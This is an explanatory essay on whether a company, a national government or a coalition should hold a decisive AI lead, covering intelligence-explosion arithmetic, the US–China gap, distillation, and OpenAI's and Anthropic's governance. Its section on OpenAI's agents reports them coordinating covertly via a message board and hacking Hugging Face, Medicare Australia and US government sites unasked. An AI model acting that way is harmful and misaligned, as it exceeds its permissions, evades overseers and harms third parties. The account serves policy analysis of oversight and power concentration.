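# Who should hold a decisive AI lead: a company, a national government or a coalition

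## What a decisive AI lead is and who could hold one

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence is an advantage large enough that its holder could prevail over every rival if it chose to. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 called it a decisive strategic advantage and defined it as enough to achieve "complete world domination". Such a lead worries people who work on AI policy because the usual remedies for a bad winner (competition, elections, sanctions and, as a last resort, war) work only if somebody else is still strong enough to push back. They therefore disagree about whether the winner should be a private company, the US government, a group of democracies, or a body that every state can join.

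What counts as a decisive lead is relative, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. A decisive lead also requires more than the power to destroy, because a state with nuclear weapons can ruin a rival without being able to rule it. A lead is a capacity that its holder may not use. If the holder used it fully, the result could be what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can put down any threat to its supremacy.

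Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though authors differ on how capable it must be. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Frontier companies, the private firms that train the most capable models, are closest to building either. Their most closely guarded asset is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

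### From an ordinary lead to a decisive one

Leads in technology usually shrink as competitors learn from whoever went first. An intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, could make a lead grow instead. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe the classic version as a feedback loop in software. AI develops better training algorithms and synthetic data, which produce a more capable AI that improves the software again. A developer that enters the loop first moves further ahead of rivals who still depend on human researchers.

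Suppose a single number could measure capability, and one project is six months ahead of another. If capability grows tenfold a year, the leader is about 3 times as capable (the square root of 10). If it grows a thousandfold a year, the same six-month lead makes the leader about 32 times as capable (the square root of 1,000).

The lead widens while the leader is growing at the faster rate and the follower is still growing at the slower one. Suppose each project grows tenfold a year until its AI can take over the research, and a thousandfold a year from then on. The leader is 3 times ahead when it reaches that point. When the follower reaches it six months later, the leader is 32 times ahead, a gap that would have taken a year and a half to cover at the old rate. After that, the ratio holds steady unless growth speeds up again.

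A 32-fold edge on some index of capability may not be decisive. Nobody knows how it would convert into factories, weapons or political control, and the conversion might be slow. The follower is also only six months behind, so if the leader does nothing with its advantage, in six months the follower will have everything the leader has today. A lead of this kind is therefore decisive only if the leader can do something irreversible within those six months, such as disabling the other project.

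### The lead in December 2026

Nobody holds a decisive lead now. The most capable publicly available models come from American companies, with Anthropic in front and OpenAI and Google its main competitors. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to measure how far the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading models. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Kimi was 93 days behind, because an earlier Claude model had reached its score 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day and shrink when a strong new open-weight model is released. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights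 on 4 November.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average in the first months of 2026. It also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. The gap also depends on what is tested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government evaluators, found that Moonshot's July model, Kimi K3, was well below the latest frontier models at cyberattack tasks, although Moonshot advertised world-class scores on several general benchmarks. *China narrowing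 AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives a performance gap of around 3 percent, which is hard to compare with a lag in months.

Recent figures put the gap at roughly three to eight months, which is small at present rates of progress. Even with thousandfold growth each year, a three-month lead would amount to a factor of five or six. All of these figures are based on models that outsiders can use, and Raschka warns that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An intelligence explosion would presumably also begin with private models, so the public gap could look reassuring for some time after it had stopped being a good measure of the actual lead.

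### How followers close the gap

Followers can catch up more cheaply through distillation than by repeating the leader's work. In distillation, a stronger model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and developers train their own model on the useful outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report drawn from more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers can thus pay for an answer once and reuse it many times. Their model does not acquire all of the stronger model's abilities, and they still need advanced chips.

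American companies say that Chinese competitors now distill their models on a very large scale, in violation of their terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies. The agencies specified which American models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop, and added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

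The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation as baseless in fact and in law (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, and said that American companies disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own research reports. The ministry accused the US government of using its security agencies to protect a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

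It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an obvious interest in the answer it gave.

The limits of distillation matter more to a decisive lead than its present scale. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that Chinese companies can "never get ahead" because they distil American models, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. That seems right for a developer that only distils, but wrong for one that saves effort by distilling and also does its own research. However, distillation requires access to a model's outputs. A project that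 kept its best models to itself during an intelligence explosion would give rivals nothing to distil, and the gap would open at the worst moment for them.

Theft of weights has no such limit, because a thief who copies the file has the whole model, including abilities the owner never offered to the public. A 32-fold lead in models disappears immediately, and the owner keeps only its advantage in chips, staff and know-how. Prosecutors have already brought a case over lesser secrets. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

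### The first AGI project as a world government

*AGI and World Government*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026 as work in progress, argues that a decisive lead could make the first project to build AGI the de facto government of the world, without anyone having planned it.

The argument assumes that developers can align AI, meaning they can make it reliably pursue the aims they give it. Somebody then has to choose those aims. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, and so control over the AGI and any systems the project builds next. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and unless others intervene quickly, the board controls AI that nobody else can match. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or stop everyone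 else from building superintelligence. Forethought's author calls these examples speculative. The project could also hand power back, for instance by publishing the weights, but it would decide whether to do so.

How likely one project is to gain a decisive lead depends on how fast the intelligence explosion goes, how long it lasts, and how far the project can get without relying on outsiders. Forethought does not claim to know any of these, only that nobody can rule out the extreme values. It also lists the possibility that bottlenecks slow progress sharply, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments adapt to AGI without much difficulty.

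Of the three, a company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor what the company does, and can take it over by force. No higher authority can do this to a national government, but other countries could threaten war or withhold components needed for chip production until it gave them access to its model weights. These threats would be less effective against a coalition of governments, which could contain the entire chip supply chain and leave fewer adversaries outside.

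Forethought tentatively favours government leadership over company leadership. It argues that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for political power, so a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board and become a dictator. The government would also probably intervene anyway, in haste and without allies. In a footnote to the version on the discussion site LessWrong, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the author concedes that governments face fewer checks than companies, so a push for government leadership might itself concentrate power. This is a serious difficulty for the argument, because government leadership looks better on the assumption that the winner will rule the world, but also makes that outcome more likely. Someone who expects governments to restrain a company in time can accept most of the reasoning and still prefer the company.

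The same footnotes include a calculation that favours several governments over one. If any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16%. This assumes that the four are independent, but authoritarian politics can take hold in several allied countries at once. It also assumes that each leader has a real veto. If all the data centres are in one country and that country's soldiers guard them, its leader may not need the others' agreement.

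Forethought would not invite every state into the coalition. It doubts that the US would surrender so much power, and fears that pressing for a global democracy would lead the US to act alone. It also argues that going from a single ruler to a hundred million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from the hundreds of millions in a democratic coalition to all eight billion increases it by only about one. This argument has some force as a rough count of moral viewpoints, but it does not show that the billions outside would accept the result. Forethought itself expects that excluded countries might steal model weights, neglect safety or launch military strikes to prevent it. It therefore wants them to receive major benefits and credible assurances of their sovereignty, and wants the coalition's own arrangements to be temporary.

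One reader on LessWrong disputed that any of these governments would stay in charge. The reader argued that whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could soon make themselves posthuman, and that an AI built to forbid this would already be the real ruler.

### Four candidates and a trade-off

Four kinds of actor could hold a decisive lead. A company could gain one by extending the smaller lead that frontier companies have today. A national government could take over or direct AI development in its own country. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sketches how the US might do so under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. Several democracies could jointly own and oversee a project, or a global body open to rivals as well as allies could run one.

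Each choice carries a different mix of risks. With many developers, dangerous technology spreads, because each additional organisation that holds the most capable models could misuse them, release them irreversibly or have them stolen. Developers also race, cutting back on safety to stay ahead of a competitor or catch up with one, a pressure that researchers have modelled formally. Centralisation, which means reducing the number of projects that train frontier models, in the extreme case to one, eases both problems. But it brings power concentration, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists better information security among the possible benefits of more government involvement, and abuse of power and reduced innovation among the possible drawbacks of centralising. A country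 that merges its companies into one project may still race against a foreign one, in which case it concentrates power without removing the pressure to cut back on safety.

Five questions apply to any candidate:

1. Does it have an incentive to be safe, so that it would slow down when a model looks dangerous even at some cost to itself?
2. Can it keep the weights from thieves, including foreign intelligence services and its own staff?
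3. Who could stop its leaders from abusing their power, and would those people still be able to once the lead had become decisive?
4. Have the people who would live under the result consented to it, or had any say in it?
5. Is it feasible, given who would have to agree and how little time there may be?

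## A company in the lead: Anthropic and OpenAI

Letting a company lead requires the least change, since private companies already train the most capable models. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic also thought about who should control AGI long before anyone was close to building it. Each group concluded that its own organisation should be in the lead and set up an unusual legal structure to limit what its leaders could do with that position.

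### Why the founders wanted to be in front

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they feared Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Musk worried that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could use AGI to become a dictator.

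In 2017, OpenAI's founders discussed creating a for-profit arm, and Musk wanted control of it. Two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, replied by email that they shared Musk's wish to prevent an AGI dictatorship, and that this was a reason not to build a company in which he could become the dictator. Musk left the board in early 2018. The emails became public years later, when he sued OpenAI.

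In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge itself because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

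If OpenAI kept the promise, one competitor would drop out just when racing is most dangerous. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) draws on Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* to argue that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, each sincerely believe that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. A chief executive who believes this will not judge that a rival qualifies, so the promise may never take effect. Anthropic is now narrowly ahead on public models, and OpenAI is still competing with it.

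Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that powerful AI was probably coming whatever they did, that developers who cared about safety should be among those building it, and that much safety research requires frontier models. Amodei also described a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on its competitors to match them. In September 2023, for example, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

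It is hard to say how much of this was Anthropic's doing, because governments were asking companies for such policies at the same time. Competitors can also copy a policy document much more easily than a decision to hold back a profitable model. And a company has to stay near the front to put pressure on others, so a race to the top on safety still involves a good deal of competition to build more capable models.

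Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to critics who dismiss all of this as marketing that the leaders of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. That is good evidence that they are sincere about the danger, but it does not show that they should be the ones in the lead. Any founder can argue from the danger to their own leadership, and several have, so the argument for one trustworthy leader has so far produced more competitors. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

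### Who could stop OpenAI's chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Their legal position was strong, since a non-profit has no shareholders to outvote its directors. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. According to Chris Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Altman returned after four days and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. The episode therefore suggests that a board can struggle to keep out a popular chief executive, but it shows little about how a board would handle a dangerous model.

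In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove all of the business's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

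Stokel-Walker describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. After that, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures, and can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. If Altman defied the committee, the directors of the business could dismiss him, and if they refused, the foundation could replace the directors.

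But many people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors would often be overruling themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made two partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

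The power to halt a release would do little against a chief executive who meant to misuse a decisive lead, because he could use the best model inside the company without releasing it. The main check would then be dismissal, which failed at OpenAI in 2023 because the company could not function without its staff. If AI did most of the research, the staff could no longer reverse a dismissal by threatening to leave, but they also could not stop a chief executive by refusing to work for him. The outcome would depend heavily on whose instructions the AI followed during the dispute.

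### Who could stop Anthropic's chief executive

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It too is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five classes of stock that separate financial stakes from control.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
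|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the co-founders' personal holdings | 49.9% of the general vote, split among all the shares | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
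| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust is meant to be a body of five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. It began with the right to choose one of five directors, and was to choose more as time passed or the company raised money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It has had the right to choose four of seven since February, as Nicholas Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

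Dario Amodei therefore answers to a board whose majority the trust can choose. Four directors could dismiss him. If they refused, the trustees could replace them with directors who would, and the founders' 50.1% does not count in those elections. This arrangement looks stronger than OpenAI's because the trustees are separate from the company's board.

The trust's majority is less secure in practice if seats stay empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October, before the offering. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The trust therefore had no majority, and Amodei, as chief executive, had the right to break ties.

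The trustees would also have to notice a problem in time. They have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), and act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

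Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic has given votes to the same kind of coalition that brought Altman back in 2023, and a chief executive backed by the founders and staff could legally overrule the trustees. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check what else might limit the trust. An earlier LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that the agreement could leave the trust weak in practice even if nobody intended that.

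The founders' control ends only if enough of them leave. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been left at the company for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote the share. Without a majority, its vote follows the split among Class A holders. Four founders must now agree, but if only three were left, two would be enough, and those two could be the Amodei siblings. After the share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow shareholders' efforts to replace the board.

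### The case for a company

Companies employ the people who know how to train frontier models, and they can fund the work quickly. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a concurrent private sale, according to Zinner, and it did not need a legislature to approve the money. If a government took over a company's staff and computers, the staff might leave. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how quickly they could threaten to do so. But a developer that can move quickly can also reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has worked out how to control them.

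A company also has no army or police. It cannot jail its critics, and the state could arrest its chief executive if he broke the law. This is probably the best argument for letting a company hold the lead, and Forethought makes it too. But a decisive lead is also a lead over governments, so the state's advantage in force protects the public only if officials act before the lead becomes decisive. They may not know when that is, because they may not be able to see the company's private models.

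Companies are subject to law, and the law sometimes constrains them. California's attorney general had the power to object to OpenAI's reorganisation and used it to obtain written guarantees of the foundation's control. Courts are slower. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A judge can issue an emergency order much faster, but only if someone outside the company finds out what is happening and brings a case. Competition disciplines a company that is slightly ahead, because its customers can go elsewhere, but they no longer can once the lead is decisive.

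### The case against a company

The most common objection is that a company will put profit before safety. According to Zinner, Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due within twelve months of the end of September. Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and notes that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company in that position has far more reason to start an intelligence explosion than to delay one.

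Anthropic can reply that its structure keeps investors from forcing its decision. In the filing, it warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. That answers the worry about shareholders, but suppliers could also apply pressure through their contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses its rent. Zinner cautions that nothing shows a supplier has used these rights that way. Still, a pause long enough to hurt revenue would put the company's ability to pay its bills in question, whatever its directors thought about safety. Fortune counts only three for-profit companies that have ever let guardians of a mission override investors: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where Fortune judges that the arrangement failed spectacularly.

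Nobody elected these companies. Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but the public cannot enforce it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties. A national government also has no mandate from the other 95% of the world's population, but its own voters can remove it. Selling or giving shares to people in many countries might narrow this gap in accountability, though shares need not come with any control, as Anthropic's example shows.

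Companies are also poorly placed to protect their models from a determined state. In a 2024 study of how to secure model weights, the think tank RAND judged that defending them against the most capable intelligence services was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Government control doesn't guarantee security either, since Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project stole the design of the plutonium bomb. A company could accept help with security without giving up ownership, which would make it safer from foreign governments. But it would be more exposed to its own government, because an agency that guards the weights is also well placed to take them.

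The last objection is that a handful of founders would hold the power. Founder control is common in the industry. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The founders' best defence is that someone has to be able to resist investors, and that people who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity are less likely to be motivated by money. However, Cowen thinks these chief executives already have plenty of money and are competing for the power to achieve their aims before anyone else does, so money may be the wrong motive to worry about. Giving away stock does not reduce that power, because the founders can give away nearly all of it and keep their share of the controlling vote.

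### A tie in place of a winner

Cowen would like Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's company, Meta and Google to finish roughly level in a market that stays highly competitive. This outcome is attractive if each chief executive is right to distrust the others, because nobody has to work out which of them deserves trust. Each company would also have the means and the motive to expose or resist another that tried to dominate.

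Whether a tie could last depends on how close the companies are. On the simple model of growth used earlier, the speed-up that turns a six-month lead into a 32-fold advantage would turn a one-month lead into only about a 1.8-fold advantage. Companies weeks apart could probably keep each other in check through an intelligence explosion, but companies half a year apart might not, even though they would look roughly level today.

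A tie would also not reduce racing or the risk of theft. This doesn't much trouble Cowen, who sees ordinary competition at higher stakes than usual and does not share the view that these companies could act without much constraint. Someone who takes the possibility of a decisive lead seriously has more reason to worry, because each of the five companies would have a strong incentive to break the tie. Cowen suggests watching what the companies spend on computing power and discounting their talk of a pause. As of September, that spending was still accelerating.

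## How the leading companies used their discretion in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide how closely to monitor their own models, when to report accidents, whether to slow down, and what to do with a discovery that any intelligence service would want. The law left most of these decisions to them.

### OpenAI's agents

In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were working as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and nobody had asked them to attack the platform. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the models had shared a message board for months, but OpenAI noticed it only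 after the break-in. In August, OpenAI conceded that it could have prevented the attack by reacting sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Months before the problem occurred, some OpenAI employees warned managers that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during testing. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) takes this account from a New York Times investigation that drew partly on company emails. If the account is right, it is the clearest example from 2026 of a company putting its schedule ahead of a safety concern raised by its staff.

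In June an OpenAI agent breached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Around the same time, agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found these last two intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. By 16 October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

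OpenAI was slow to tell the people affected by the Medicare breach. It learned of the breach in August but did not inform the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox, according to Görgen. Days later it published its own protocol for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that omitted the Medicare breach. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age.

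Publishing 19 cases is still to the company's credit, and a company that publishes more incidents than its competitors may just be more open. Amodei says Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. But a company that publishes such a list decides what goes on it and can include only what it has noticed, so 19 is a minimum.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. An advocacy group had already filed a class action under the state's anti-hacking law. The threat of damages may make companies more careful. But California took four months to file, most of the six-month lead in the earlier example.

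OpenAI became more cautious. It initially limited the strongest hacking capabilities of its next model, Astra, to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Altman also said that OpenAI would postpone its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), so the postponement may not have cost it much.

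### Anthropic's call to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI development should slow down, for two reasons. The first was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. The second was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

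He proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Coordination among democracies: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
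3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to that step immediately. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had started work. He also set out principles for a law that would bind every frontier company.

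Anthropic's CEO also announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

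Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That is about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. Most of the progress still happens because research continues while pretraining is delayed. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

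The delay could still be useful. The forecast covers when dangerous capabilities arrive, but not how well Anthropic has secured and aligned the model by then. If six weeks of security work keeps a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights, it could be worth far more than three days. Outsiders can't yet tell what Anthropic achieved in that time.

The 14-day wait looks more useful than the six-week delay because it applies each time a better model is ready to speed up AI research. Lifland estimates that if developers kept to it throughout an intelligence explosion, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland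 considers even this far too short because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. For now, the 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, which can drop it at any time.

The delay is nonetheless some evidence that Anthropic's calls for restraint are not empty. In June, after the company floated a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is probably a bigger sacrifice than the delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had welcomed earlier temporary changes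 of pace but told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", which one company's decision to wait cannot provide, even if it is sincere.

### Should the leader set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects to the head of the leading AI company deciding how fast the whole industry moves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because a law requiring practices that Anthropic has already adopted would cost its competitors more, and that Anthropic can revise the proposals when they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

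Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators are unlikely to stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside its staff, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually, and if the industry's own funders match the salaries, the evaluators will not be independent. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited.

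METR's findings about OpenAI show that evaluators without legal powers can still be useful. But METR made those findings after the attack, and an evaluator that a company can send away is least dependable when it disagrees with the company.

Amodei's second essay answers part of the objection. He calls for laws that require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block a dangerous model's training, internal use or release. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The power to block internal use would heavily constrain Anthropic, since the leading company will usually be the first to build a model that alarms the government. That makes the proposal hard to see as a scheme to protect its lead. Until such a law passes, though, Anthropic still makes these decisions itself.

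Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works to some extent from behind, though it works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This weakens the case for being in front. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers better safety practices too little to justify speeding up the field if even Anthropic's are inadequate.

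Some critics go further than Karpf and call the warnings a corporate plot to make the product sound impressive, distract from its present harms, or obtain rules that shut out smaller competitors. Alexander replies that these plots would be incredibly dumb business strategies, and points to the founders' early warnings and to experts with no stake in the companies who are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic this September, probably giving up millions of dollars in equity, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

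Alexander's evidence against a plot is strong, but Karpf does not allege one. The evidence also somewhat supports Karpf's argument, because if people outside the companies understand the danger as well as those inside, the companies have less claim to be the only ones fit to decide how fast to go.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page safety commitment with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give a team enough authority to prevent the models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to hire outside auditors and to have an independent board committee review the reports.

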